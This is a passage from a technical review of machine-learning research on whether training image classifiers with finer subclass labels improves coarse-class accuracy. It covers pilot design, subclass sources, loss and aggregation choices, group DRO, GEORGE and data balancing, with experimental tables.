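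In deeper networks, having more weights per training image did not always favour fine labels. Pirovano and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, which scan an image for small local patterns, on 400 to 24,000 images from eight CIFAR-10 subclasses. One network had a single convolutional layer, one had three, and the third was a version of AlexNet, an older and much larger design. They ran every comparison on two groupings of the subclasses. One separated animals from vehicles, and the other mixed them, with planes, dogs, ships and deer in one class and trucks, cats, cars and birds in the other.

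In all three designs, finer labels did better on the mixed grouping, where redundancy was presumably lower. In the one-layer network, as in the earlier small networks, finer labels helped more as the number of weights per image rose. But in AlexNet, which had far more weights per image, finer labels lost their advantage as that ratio rose. The number of weights per image is therefore a poor guide to whether finer labels will help a large network.

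### Why results on animals and vehicles disagree

Pirovano and colleagues use animals against vehicles as their standard example of high redundancy, yet fine labels halved Chen and colleagues' errors on that task. The number of subclasses may partly explain the difference. Pirovano and colleagues found no gain at any training set size when each coarse class had two subclasses, but fine labels helped when each had four and images were scarce. Chen and colleagues used six animals and four vehicles, and more subclasses may give a network more useful features to learn.

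The networks also differed greatly in size. Chen and colleagues' had 18 layers and 11.1 million weights, or about 220 for each training image. The small network that never gained from finer labels had one hidden layer of 30 neurons and about 92,000 weights, which is fewer than 5 per image if it trains on all 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. A network that small has to use part of its capacity to tell cats from dogs. The larger one probably had enough capacity to learn both tasks, so high redundancy would do it little harm.

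Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet also had plenty of it and showed the reversal. The two set-ups also differed in depth, layer design and training settings. Neither paper tests these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

In both papers, finer labels help less with classifying animals against vehicles than with mixed groupings, at least in points of accuracy. Low redundancy seems to make a gain more likely or larger, but a gain is still possible when redundancy is high.

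### Pretrained networks and transformers

Most current image classifiers start from a network pretrained on a large, general image collection, and many are transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part. Pirovano and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and left transformers for future work. Esteva and colleagues started from a pretrained network and still gained from finer labels, but their network was an older convolutional one.

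Finer labels made coarse classification worse in a recent test on pretrained networks, including two transformers. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, trained networks to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The coarse labels were "real" and "fake". The fine labels kept "real" as one class and divided "fake" by the program that generated the image. To get a coarse answer, they added up the probabilities of all the known generators. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

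| Pretrained network | Type | Real or fake labels | Generator labels, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 94.56 | 92.47 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Transformer | 92.05 | 85.65 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 85.08 | 81.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 88.76 | 87.78 |

Using the probability of the most likely generator instead of the sum made little difference on average. It brought EfficientNet-B0 to 88.54%, almost level with coarse training, but the other networks still did worse than with coarse training.

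These figures are for unseen subclasses, because at each stage Pellegrini and colleagues trained on generators released up to a certain date and tested on the next four to appear. The loss need not carry over to new images from known generators, where generator labels might have helped. The fine labels may also have been highly redundant, since much of what distinguishes one generator from another could be irrelevant to whether an image is real. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that a pretrained network will benefit from finer labels.

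*Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) argues the opposite, that separating the generators can help. Its evidence for this is a plot of the features that two networks computed for images from a generator absent from training. The images form a tight cluster in the network that treats each generator as a class, but are scattered in the network trained only to tell real images from fake ones. However, the first network also used a different detection method, so the labels may not have caused the difference, and the plot doesn't measure accuracy.

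### Two quick proxies for redundancy

Pirovano and colleagues could not find a measure of boundary redundancy that works for every kind of data, but they tested two proxies that need only coarse labels. One is the accuracy of a linear classifier on the coarse task. If a straight boundary separates the coarse classes well, the task needs few of the boundaries between subclasses, so redundancy is probably high.

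The other proxy is the silhouette score, which measures how well the coarse classes form separate groups. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other examples in its own class and b its average distance to those in the other class. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score of the dataset is the average of s. It lies between −1 and 1. If a is 4 and b is 5, for instance, s is 0.2. A high score means that the classes are well separated, which again suggests high redundancy and little benefit from finer labels.

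Pirovano and colleagues tested both proxies on only one dataset, grouping eight kinds of clothing into two coarse classes in different ways. Both proxies correlated with the gain from fine labels in the expected direction, at −0.62 for the linear classifier and −0.43 for the silhouette score. Squaring these correlations shows that the linear classifier accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the gain, and the silhouette score for about 18%.

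The proxies can't be used to choose between different ways of dividing the same coarse classes, because they don't depend on the subclasses. In the experiment with circles, the coarse labels never changed, so both proxies would have had the same value at every level of redundancy, even though the gain varied. The Average Confusion Ratio does depend on the subclasses, so it usefully complements the proxies once the first network has been trained on fine labels.

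### Running a pilot

None of these measures is reliable alone, so it is safest to test finer labels on a sample of the data before paying to label the rest. The steps below combine the controls from these experiments.

1. Calculate the two proxies from the coarse labels. High values are a reason to expect little, but not to cancel the pilot. Distances between raw pixels mean little for ordinary photographs, so it may be better to calculate the silhouette score on features from a pretrained network, though Pirovano and colleagues did not test this.

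2. Collect subclass labels for a random sample of training images and for a separate test set. Train the coarse and fine networks on exactly the same images. If the fine network gets extra photographs along with its extra labels, the comparison can't separate the two.

3. Match the networks' capacity. In a small network, the extra outputs can add a noticeable share of the weights, so the coarse network needs more hidden neurons to compensate. On the circles, Pirovano and colleagues gave it 150 and the fine network 60, which makes roughly 600 and 670 weights. In a large network, the adjustment hardly matters. Going from two outputs to ten added about 4,000 weights to Chen and colleagues' 11.1 million on CIFAR-10. Both networks should also get the same effort in tuning the learning rate and other settings.

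4. Repeat each comparison from several random starting points. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s × √(2/n). With s at 0.5 points, that is 0.41 points for three runs and 0.16 for twenty. Three runs would be enough to detect a gain of 3 points, but a gain of 0.5 could easily be chance.

5. Train a control network on random subclasses. Shuffle the subclass labels once within each coarse class before training, so that every image keeps its coarse label and every subclass keeps its size. If the control does as well as the network with real subclasses, the content of the labels is not what helped. Beating the control isn't enough, because randomising the labels can push accuracy below that of coarse training, as it did on CIFAR-10. The real subclasses have to beat both the control and the coarse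 network.

6. Run the comparison at several training-set sizes, such as a quarter, half and all of the sample. Fine labels often help most when images are scarce, so a small pilot can exaggerate the benefit for the full dataset. If the gain shrinks steadily as the sample grows, it may vanish or turn into a loss by the time all the images are in use. It is best to use the network intended for the final classifier, because AlexNet's reversal shows that a smaller one may give the wrong answer.

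7. Score both networks on each subclass as well as on average coarse accuracy. Hong and colleagues expect finer labels to help mainly on rare images, where the average would barely register a gain.

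## Choosing the subclasses

A pilot can only test subclasses that someone has already chosen, and the same photographs can be divided in many ways, such as sorting dogs by breed, size or coat. The labels can come from experts who have already drawn up a taxonomy, people hired to label the images, an algorithm that clusters similar images, or a model that proposes subclasses and sorts the images into them. These sources differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce.

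| Source | Main cost | Typical error | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert taxonomy | Little, if the images already have its labels | Experts drew the distinctions for another purpose, so some don't show in the images | Very small subclasses, or pairs that a network keeps confusing even in training |
| New annotation | Payment for each image, and specialists for subtle distinctions | Annotators mix up subclasses that look alike | Two annotators give the same image different labels |
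| Clustering | Computing time | Clusters follow background, lighting or pose | People looking at a cluster can't name what its images share |
| Model proposals | Computing time and human checks | The model overlooks subclasses it doesn't know and repeats the same mistakes | In a sample that people have checked, the errors fall mostly in a few subclasses |

Even a widely used taxonomy can contain arbitrary divisions. CIFAR-100 divides ten kinds of vehicle into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2", a split that *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić, 2024) calls arbitrary. The paper also illustrates why new annotation can be expensive. Biologists can easily tell B-cells from T-cells, but to separate two subtypes of T-cell they have to identify a very small number of specific markers.

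New labels may still cost less than new images. Chen and colleagues recommend relabelling when images are hard to obtain, and their data-efficiency results give a rough break-even price. With fine labels, 40% of the CIFAR-10 images were enough, so fine labelling would have been cheaper if an image with a fine label cost less than 2.5 times as much as one with a coarse label. On the CIFAR-100 animals task, where fine labels saved fewer images, the break-even ratio was only 1.25.

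### Moving up and down a taxonomy

A taxonomy with several levels lets researchers vary how fine the labels are without changing the images. Hong and colleagues did this with ImageNet-21k, a collection of 12.7 million training photographs with 21,843 labels. The labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the specific to the general. Going up one level replaces each label with its parent, so "poodle" might become "dog".

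They pretrained a vision transformer at each of several levels, then trained it further on one of two tasks. One was classifying images from ImageNet-1k, a smaller collection with 1,000 classes. The other was deciding whether an ImageNet-21k photograph shows a living thing. The table shows the percentage accuracy on both tasks. The ImageNet-1k figures are from Hong and colleagues' earlier version of the paper.

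| Levels up from the finest | Pretraining labels | ImageNet-1k | Living thing or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,843 | 82.51 | 93.44 |
| 1 | 5,995 | 81.28 | 93.24 |
| 2 | 2,281 | 80.26 | 93.30 |
| 4 | 519 | 77.53 | 93.03 |
| 6 | 160 | 75.53 | 92.69 |
| 9 | 38 | 72.75 | 92.45 |
| Target labels only | 1,000 or 2 | 77.91 | 92.10 |

The ImageNet-1k column is weaker evidence for fine-grained training, though it looks more impressive. Its last three pretraining levels have fewer labels than the target task, so they show what happens when labels are too coarse. The 77.91% baseline comes from another paper and was trained on about a tenth as many images, yet pretraining with 519 labels did slightly worse. This suggests that extra images are of limited use if their labels are too coarse.

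In the living-thing task, every network saw the same photographs and only the pretraining labels changed. The network pretrained on the finest labels made 17% fewer errors than the baseline. Hong and colleagues ran each pretraining only once because it took so much computing. The finest-label network's accuracy also varied from 92.29% to 93.44% depending on the schedule for further training. Even the lowest figure beats the best baseline, so the schedule alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

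### Human labels, clusters and random labels

The most direct comparison of label sources used iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things with a biological taxonomy. Hong and colleagues took 500,000 training images and 11 broad target classes. They pretrained a 34-layer network on one set of labels, then trained it again on the 11 classes. The baseline used the 11 coarse labels in both stages and had an error of 5.25%. A single round of coarse training gave 5.87%, so a fair comparison has to include the baseline's second round.

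Besides the taxonomy, they tried labels assigned at random and labels from k-means clustering. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, then repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its images. They measured distances using CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions. They clustered the images of each coarse class separately in one version and the whole dataset at once in another, so that a cluster in the second could contain both birds and insects. The table gives the error on the 11 classes, in per cent, with the number of pretraining labels in brackets.

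| Pretraining labels | Fewest labels | Lowest error | Most labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological taxonomy | 5.40 (13) | 4.79 (1,103) | 4.84 (6,485) |
| Clusters inside each coarse class | 5.14 (22) | 5.14 (22) | 5.37 (22,528) |
| Clusters across the whole dataset | 5.52 (22) | 5.42 (44) | 5.47 (5,632) |
| Random labels | 6.61 (22) | 6.10 (1,408) | 6.54 (500,000) |

Subclasses from the taxonomy did best, removing about 9% of the baseline's errors. Clustering within each coarse class achieved roughly a quarter of that gain, and only when there were few clusters. Clustering across the whole dataset never beat the baseline. One of these clusters can span several coarse classes, so they aren't strictly subclasses, and a network can separate them without learning what distinguishes a bird from an insect. Pretraining on random labels did worse than skipping pretraining and training once on the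 coarse labels.

Uneven cluster sizes don't explain why the taxonomy did better than k-means. To check whether k-means did worse because some clusters had too few images, Hong and colleagues chose, for each coarse class, the largest number of clusters that kept every cluster above a minimum size. The lowest error was then 5.17%, no better than before.

In all these experiments, the network's final training stage used coarse labels, and nobody added up subclass probabilities. The results show which labels produce useful features, but adding up the probabilities might make the differences between label sources larger or smaller.

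### The U-shaped error curve

With the biological taxonomy, the error fell and then rose slightly as the labels became finer. It was 5.40% with 13 labels, 5.10% with 51, 4.83% with 273 and 4.79% with 1,103, then 4.82% with 4,884 and 4.84% with 6,485. The error was highest with 13 labels because so few labels give a network almost nothing to learn beyond the 11 classes.

On the right side of the curve, each label has fewer images, and the differences between labels become less relevant to the coarse task. Each label has about 450 images at the lowest point and 77 at the finest level. With 77 images, a network may separate two similar species by accidental details of the photographs, such as the background.

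The finest possible labelling gives every image its own label. Two photographs of the same robin then have different labels, and training penalises the network for treating them alike, even if they differ only in the angle of the light or a twig in the background.

The loss identity shows that using one label per image makes most of the initial loss depend on differences that the coarse task should ignore. Suppose the 11 coarse classes are equally large and the network starts by giving each of 500,000 labels the same probability. The total loss is then ln 500,000, or about 13.1. The coarse loss is ln 11, or about 2.4, and the within-class loss is the remaining 10.7. With 1,103 equally sized labels, the within-class loss would start at only 4.6.

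The rise on the right is small, however. For the 34-layer network, the difference between 4.79% and 4.84% is about the size of the variation between runs. The error of a 50-layer network rose more clearly, from 4.20% with 1,103 labels to 4.33% with 6,485, but stayed below its baseline of 4.43%. One label per image raised that network's error to 5.13%, but random labels shared between images gave an error at least as high. Meaningless labels clearly did harm here, but a real taxonomy that is somewhat too fine seems to do only minor harm.

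The living-thing task showed no U-shaped curve, perhaps because its labels never became fine enough for accuracy to fall. Even the finest labels had about 580 images each on average, more than those at the best level on iNaturalist.

### How much noise the labels can contain

Clustering takes little effort, but its labels can be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of such errors with their randomised-label experiment on CIFAR-10, which did not use a clustering algorithm. Randomising 1% of the subclass labels cut the gain over coarse training from 0.78 points to 0.52, and randomising 30% turned it into a loss of 0.70. A straight line between their results at 3% and 10% reaches zero gain at about 5%.

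Errors from real clustering are more consistent than random ones. If k-means puts all dogs on grass in one cluster and all dogs on sofas in another, the labels are wrong as breeds, but a network can still learn the rule behind them, which it can't do with random errors. Chen and colleagues' figures may therefore exaggerate the damage from clustering. But they are little evidence of whether the rule is useful, and learning to separate grass from sofas probably won't help a network tell dogs from cats.

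In another experiment by Hong and colleagues, clusters were no more useful than random splits. They split each of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes into two, four or eight clusters before pretraining. The lowest error on the original classes was 23.4%, compared with 23.28% for the baseline, and random splits within each class also reached 23.4%. Hong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of images, since each class had only about 1,000. But two clusters per class would leave about 500 images per cluster, slightly more than the best iNaturalist labels had. The clusters may have added little information, or the harder 1,000-class task may need more images per label.

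### Letting an algorithm choose what to label

If human labels are better but expensive, active learning can help decide which ones to pay for. An algorithm picks the examples whose labels should be most informative, and people label only those. In *Learning Hierarchically Decomposable Concepts with Active Over-Labeling*, Mo and Scott (2016) extended active learning to the labels' level of detail, requesting labels finer than the task needs. To recognise names of locations in text, for instance, they trained separate yes-or-no classifiers for narrower kinds of location, such as museums, and combined the results.

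This approach, called active over-labelling, substantially improved the area under the precision-recall curve for classifying named entities and documents, compared with both ordinary active learning and random selection. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.

Mo and Scott also dealt with the higher price of fine labels. They used a multi-armed bandit to choose between coarse and fine labels during training. This method tries several options and shifts spending towards those that have worked well. It performed well across different label prices and budgets. Chen and colleagues point out that this line of work used conventional classifiers, so the savings may not carry over to deep networks.

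Grcić and colleagues try to avoid fine annotation with FALCON, a method that discovers subclasses in data that has only coarse labels. It trains a classifier with a fixed number of subclass outputs while learning which coarse class each output belongs to.

The coarse loss doesn't penalise confusion between subclasses of the same coarse class, so FALCON adds three terms to it. The first encourages similar predictions for an image and its 20 nearest neighbours in the same coarse class. The second encourages confident predictions, and the third spreads the images over all the subclasses so that they don't all end up in one. After every 20 training steps, an optimiser reassigns the subclass outputs to coarse classes, based on which images the classifier assigns to each output.

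Grcić and colleagues scored the discovered subclasses against the true ones, using the matching that gave the highest accuracy. On CIFAR-100, FALCON put 59.6% of test images in the right subclass, compared with 74.5% for a network trained on the true subclass labels. On a set of 608 ImageNet subclasses, the figures were 53.4% and 79.1%. Removing the neighbour and confidence terms cut the CIFAR-100 score to 22.9%.

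These scores measure how well FALCON recovers subclasses that people have already defined, not whether training on its subclasses improves coarse accuracy. The user also has to supply the number of subclasses. When Grcić and colleagues used an estimate of 89 for CIFAR-100 instead of the true 100, the score fell to 54.9%. Because one term favours subclasses of equal size, FALCON may overlook very rare ones, where a classifier's errors are often hidden.

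A second set of coarse labels can make the subclasses easier to find. If one dataset groups animals by diet and another by size, together they separate small carnivores from large ones, which neither does alone. Grcić and colleagues labelled half of CIFAR-100 with its standard coarse classes and half with a different grouping. Training on both halves gave 61.5%, compared with 56.0% and 56.6% for the two halves separately. Some of that gain came from having twice as many images, but part of it remained when the researchers kept the number of images equal.

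Language models could also propose the subclasses. In the earlier version of their paper, Hong and colleagues suggest, as future work, asking a language model to split each coarse class into narrower ones, then having a model that answers questions about images assign the labels. This could supply the names that clusters usually lack, but a named subclass isn't necessarily useful, so its labels would need the same checks as any others.

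### A budget of 20,000 images

Suppose a team has 20,000 images, keeps a fifth for testing, and can label them all at any level of detail. The table shows how many images are left in each subclass. The margin is the standard error of the measured accuracy when the true accuracy is 80%. The last column assumes uneven sizes, with the second-largest subclass half as big as the largest, the third a third as big, and so on.

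| Subclasses | Training images in each | Test images in each | Margin (points) | Images in the smallest, if uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 683 |
| 100 | 160 | 40 | 6 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 3 |

A thousand subclasses are too many. Sixteen training images per subclass would rarely be enough to learn what it looks like, and four test images are too few to tell whether the network has learned it. The choice between 10 and 100 is less obvious. The best level of labels on iNaturalist had 450 training images per label, and at that ratio the team would have enough images for about 35 subclasses. Esteva and colleagues' skin classifier gained from finer labels with only about 170 images per class, although it started from a pretrained network.

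Finer labels also take longer to assign, but arranging the subclasses as a tree reduces the extra time. If each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining subclasses, an annotator needs about three questions to choose among 10 subclasses, about seven for 100, and about ten for 1,000. Going through the subclasses one by one would take far longer.

### When to stop splitting

The most obvious limit on how finely to split a class is the number of examples. A reasonable starting point is to stop when a further split would leave a subclass with fewer than a few hundred training images, then try one level coarser and one level finer in the pilot. Some branches can be split further than others, so common breeds can have their own labels while rare ones share "other dog". If mistakes on a rare subclass would be dangerous, it may still be worth labelling in the test set, even when it is too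 small to be a training label.

Annotator agreement also limits the choice of subclasses. To measure it, two people can independently label the same 500 images. If each makes mistakes at a low rate e, they will disagree on roughly 2e of the images, so 6% disagreement suggests that each mislabels about 3%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared at that noise level. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels, because annotators who follow the same mistaken rule will agree. If most of the disagreement is between two subclasses, merging them may be enough.

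The work on boundary redundancy suggests that a distinction also has to matter for the coarse boundary. One way to judge this is to train a coarse network and look at its mistakes on a small sample with subclass labels. If it mostly mistakes small, fluffy dogs for cats, labelling those breeds separately from other dogs could help it learn to tell them from cats. Dividing Labradors by colour probably wouldn't help, even with plenty of images and good agreement between annotators. None of these experiments tested whether this check selects useful labels, so a split that passes it still needs a pilot.

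## Putting subclass labels into the training objective

A team with subclass labels still has to decide how to use them in the training loss and how to turn the network's outputs into a coarse prediction. Either decision can change coarse accuracy, even with the same images and labels.

### Four ways to train on subclass labels

The simplest option is subclass cross-entropy, which Pirovano and colleagues used in their experiments. For an image from subclass k, the loss is

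L = −ln p(k)

This loss gives equal weight to its two parts, the coarse loss and the within-class loss. Pirovano and colleagues suggest weighting the within-class part separately:

L = −ln P(C) − β ln [p(k) / P(C)]

Here C is the coarse class that contains k, P(C) is the sum of the probabilities of its subclasses, and β is at most 1. Setting β to 1 gives subclass cross-entropy, and setting it to 0 removes the subclass labels from the loss. Pirovano and colleagues proposed tuning β for each dataset but did not test this.

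The derivative of this loss shows what β does. For any other subclass j in the same coarse class, with raw score u_j, it is

∂L/∂u_j = [p(j) / P(C)] × [β − (1 − P(C))]

Training lowers a score when its derivative is positive and raises it when the derivative is negative. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, cat had a probability of 0.5 and dog 0.2, so P(C) was 0.7 and the sign changes at β = 1 − P(C) = 0.3. Training lowers the dog score if β is above 0.3. With a smaller β, it raises the score, because "dog" also counts towards "animal". As P(C) rises during training, 1 − P(C) shrinks, until even a small β is enough to make the network separate cats from dogs. A small β should therefore delay the fine distinction until the network has mostly learned the coarse one.

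A third option is to give the network two output layers, or heads, on top of the same features. One head predicts the coarse class and the other the subclass:

L = −ln P_coarse(C) − λ ln p_fine(k)

The weight λ sets how much the fine head matters. After training, the coarse head gives the answer directly, so there is nothing to aggregate. But the heads can contradict each other, with one answering "cat" and the other "vehicle". Pirovano and colleagues report that earlier networks with a separate layer and loss for each level of a hierarchy improved only marginally and took a lot of custom work. (Heads can also predict levels above the coarse class, which may matter more for unseen subclasses.)

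The last option is to train in two stages. The network first minimises −ln p(k), then gets a new coarse output layer and minimises −ln P(C). Hong and colleagues did this in their iNaturalist experiments. The subclass labels affect the final network only through the weights it has at the start of the second stage, so the result can depend on that stage, as it did in the living-thing task.

Hong et al. and Pirovano et al. tested different options on different data, so we can't rank the four options from their results. Subclass cross-entropy is a sensible place to start because it has no extra weight to tune.

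### From subclass outputs to a coarse answer

Different aggregation rules can give different answers from the same outputs. Suppose a network gives three dog breeds a probability of 0.2 each and two cat breeds 0.35 and 0.05. Summing the probabilities for each animal gives "dog", 0.6 to 0.4, while choosing the animal with the most likely single breed gives "cat".

| Rule | Dog | Cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
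| Add the probabilities | 0.60 | 0.40 | Dog |
| Find the most likely subclass and look up its coarse class | | 0.35 (top subclass) | Cat |
| Score each coarse class by its largest output | 0.20 | 0.35 | Cat |
| Add the raw scores (logits) | −4.83 | −4.05 | Cat |

If the probabilities are accurate, adding them is the best rule, because the image then has a 60% chance of showing a dog and the answer "cat" would be wrong more often than right. Looking up the top subclass, as Chen and colleagues did, ignores the probability spread over the dog breeds. But addition can favour a class simply because it has more subclasses. A network that cannot recognise the image at all might give each of the five breeds 0.2, and the three dog breeds would then add up to 0.6.

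Scoring each class by its largest output always picks the same class as looking up the top subclass, but it also gives every class a score, which is useful for ranking images or setting a threshold. These scores don't add up to 1 as the sums do, so a threshold chosen for sums won't suit them. In the example, neither class would pass a threshold of 0.5. In their deepfake tests, Pellegrini and colleagues compared taking the largest output with adding the outputs.

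Adding the raw scores is an easy mistake to make in code, and it goes wrong when coarse classes have unequal numbers of subclasses. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount, so the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. If each raw score in the table is the logarithm of its probability, the total is −4.05 for cat and −4.83 for dog, so cat is higher. Adding 2 to all five scores changes none of the probabilities, but it adds 4 to the cat total and 6 to the dog total, which makes dog higher, at 1.17 against −0.05 for cat.

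Averaging the scores removes this problem but leaves another. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one unlikely breed can sink its whole class. Two cat breeds at 0.6 and 0.001 would lose to two dog breeds at 0.2 and 0.199, because the products are 0.0006 and 0.04. A program that has to work with raw scores should instead compute

S_C = ln Σ exp(u_k), summed over the subclasses k in C

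and apply softmax to these totals. The result is exactly the same as adding the probabilities.

### Subclass names without retraining

Subclasses can also help a network that has never trained on their labels. CLIP, which was pretrained on pictures and their captions, can classify an image by comparing it with a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) gave CLIP the names of subclasses at prediction time, without changing its weights.

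The method computes a probability for every subclass name and, separately, for every coarse name. It multiplies each subclass's probability by that of its coarse class, then predicts the coarse class of the subclass with the highest product. In the breed example, suppose the coarse probabilities were 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". Each dog breed would score 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the best cat breed 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the answer would change to "dog".

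The gain depended heavily on having the right list of subclasses. On the seven datasets with a known hierarchy, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with coarse names to 85.1% with the true subclass names. When Novack and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to list the subclasses, that average was only 71.7%. For a class called "equipment", GPT-3 listed garden tools such as hoes and rakes, while the images showed objects such as keyboards and mobile phones. Extra names lowered accuracy less than wrong ones did. On one dataset, adding subclasses that never appeared in the images cut the gain from 15.1 points to 13.2.

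Multiplying by the coarse probability mattered most when the list of subclasses was poor. Across all the datasets, accuracy with GPT-3's lists was 74.5% with this step and 71.6% without it. Coarse names alone gave 73.3%. With the true lists, accuracy was slightly higher without the step, at 86.4%. Novack and colleagues also tried averaging CLIP's text representations of a class's subclasses, which is roughly like averaging raw scores. This lowered accuracy with the true lists from 85.1% to 81.6%.

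Much of the benefit probably comes from replacing vague class names. One of the coarse classes in CIFAR-100 is "large man-made outdoor things", a phrase that would rarely have appeared in CLIP's training captions. An ordinary classifier learns its classes from labelled images and doesn't use their names, so it can't benefit this way.

### Subclasses as groups to protect

Subclass labels can also guide training without being prediction targets. In fine-grained training, the network has an output for each breed. Training can instead use the breed labels to set how much each image counts, so that a network with only "dog" and "cat" outputs doesn't perform poorly on a rare breed.

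The best-known method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a group g with n_g of the n examples and an average loss of L_g has a weight of n_g/n:

minimise Σ_g (n_g / n) L_g

Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max_g L_g

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a network to minimize its loss on the group where that loss is highest. They use this objective because they want the network to do well under any mixture of the groups, and the worst possible mixture consists entirely of that group. The method needs group labels in training, but the finished network doesn't use them.

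The training program keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. After computing a group's loss, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a small step size, then rescales all the weights so they still add up to 1. Each example changes the network in proportion to its group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2, updating both once with η at 0.1 changes their weights to about 0.45 and 0.55. The second group's weight continues to grow as long as its loss stays higher than the first group's.

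Group DRO alone achieves little in a network that can fit every training example, because once the loss is near zero in every group, there is almost no loss left to reduce in the worst one. On CelebA, the face photographs in which blond men are rare, ordinary training and group DRO both classified nearly every training image correctly, but both scored 41.1% on the worst subclass in the test set.

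Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by stopping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to strengthen the penalty on large weights. On CelebA, they made it a thousand times stronger than usual, and ordinary training then classified only 40.4% of the rare group's training images correctly, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. Worst-subclass accuracy on the test set was 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% for group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect. Because small groups overfit more, they also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This raised worst-subclass accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds when either may be pasted onto a water or land background.

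The table gives the worst-subclass accuracy, in per cent, that Sagawa and colleagues measured after tuning each method. Equal sampling draws training examples from every group equally often. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training pairs containing words such as "never" are usually labelled as contradictions.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
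|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 water birds on land | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailed sentences with a negation | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training. This loss is small and the gains on known subclasses are large, but the results are not evidence for fine-grained training, because none of these networks had to predict a subclass.

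### Estimating the groups with GEORGE

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which a team may not have. Sohoni and colleagues designed a four-step method called GEORGE to estimate the groups from coarse labels alone.

1. Train an ordinary network on the coarse labels.
2. Record the activity of its second-to-last layer for every training image, and compress it to one or two numbers per image.
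3. Cluster the images of each coarse class separately. The program chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score and tries splitting them further, because rare subclasses often form small clusters that standard methods miss.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Keep the version with the best accuracy on its worst cluster in the validation set, which is the data set aside for choosing between versions.

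The reasoning is that a network can't treat two subclasses differently unless its features differ between them. If it is much less accurate on one subclass, the images of that subclass must lie further towards the wrong side of the network's decision boundary, so a clustering algorithm has some chance of finding them. For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered images by a single number, their position relative to this boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to just picking out the images the first network got wrong.

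GEORGE raised worst-subclass accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. With the true subclass labels, group DRO reached 89.3% on CelebA, so GEORGE missed most of the possible gain there. On handwritten digits with most of the 8s removed, GEORGE reached 95.7%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training and 96.8% with true labels. On skin lesions, neither GEORGE nor training with the true labels clearly helped, probably because the worst subclass was inherently hard to classify. Averaged over the four datasets, GEORGE cut worst-subclass error by 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with true labels.

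The poor result on CelebA came from poor clusters. One cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of it. GEORGE even did worse there than group DRO with the coarse classes or random subsets as groups. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features of a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, blond men made up 93% of their cluster and worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3%. But the same features did worse than GEORGE's own on the other three datasets. The silhouette score didn't help in choosing between the two sets of features, because it was lower for the pretrained ones even on CelebA, where they worked better.

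GEORGE's clusters can still help find groups on which a classifier does badly. In most runs on the skin lesions, there was a cluster of harmless lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier was much less reliable on those lesions, even though its overall AUC was 0.957. However, the clusters can understate the problem. The ordinary CelebA network's accuracy was 56.7% on the worst cluster, but 40.3% on the worst true subclass.

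### Simple balancing as an alternative

Balancing the data is much simpler than group DRO and often protects rare groups about as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried equal sampling and, separately, discarding examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. On CelebA, discarding leaves four groups of 1,387 images each, together 3.4% of the training set. They tested 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-subclass accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the classifier labels as toxic or not.

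| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Discarding examples | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

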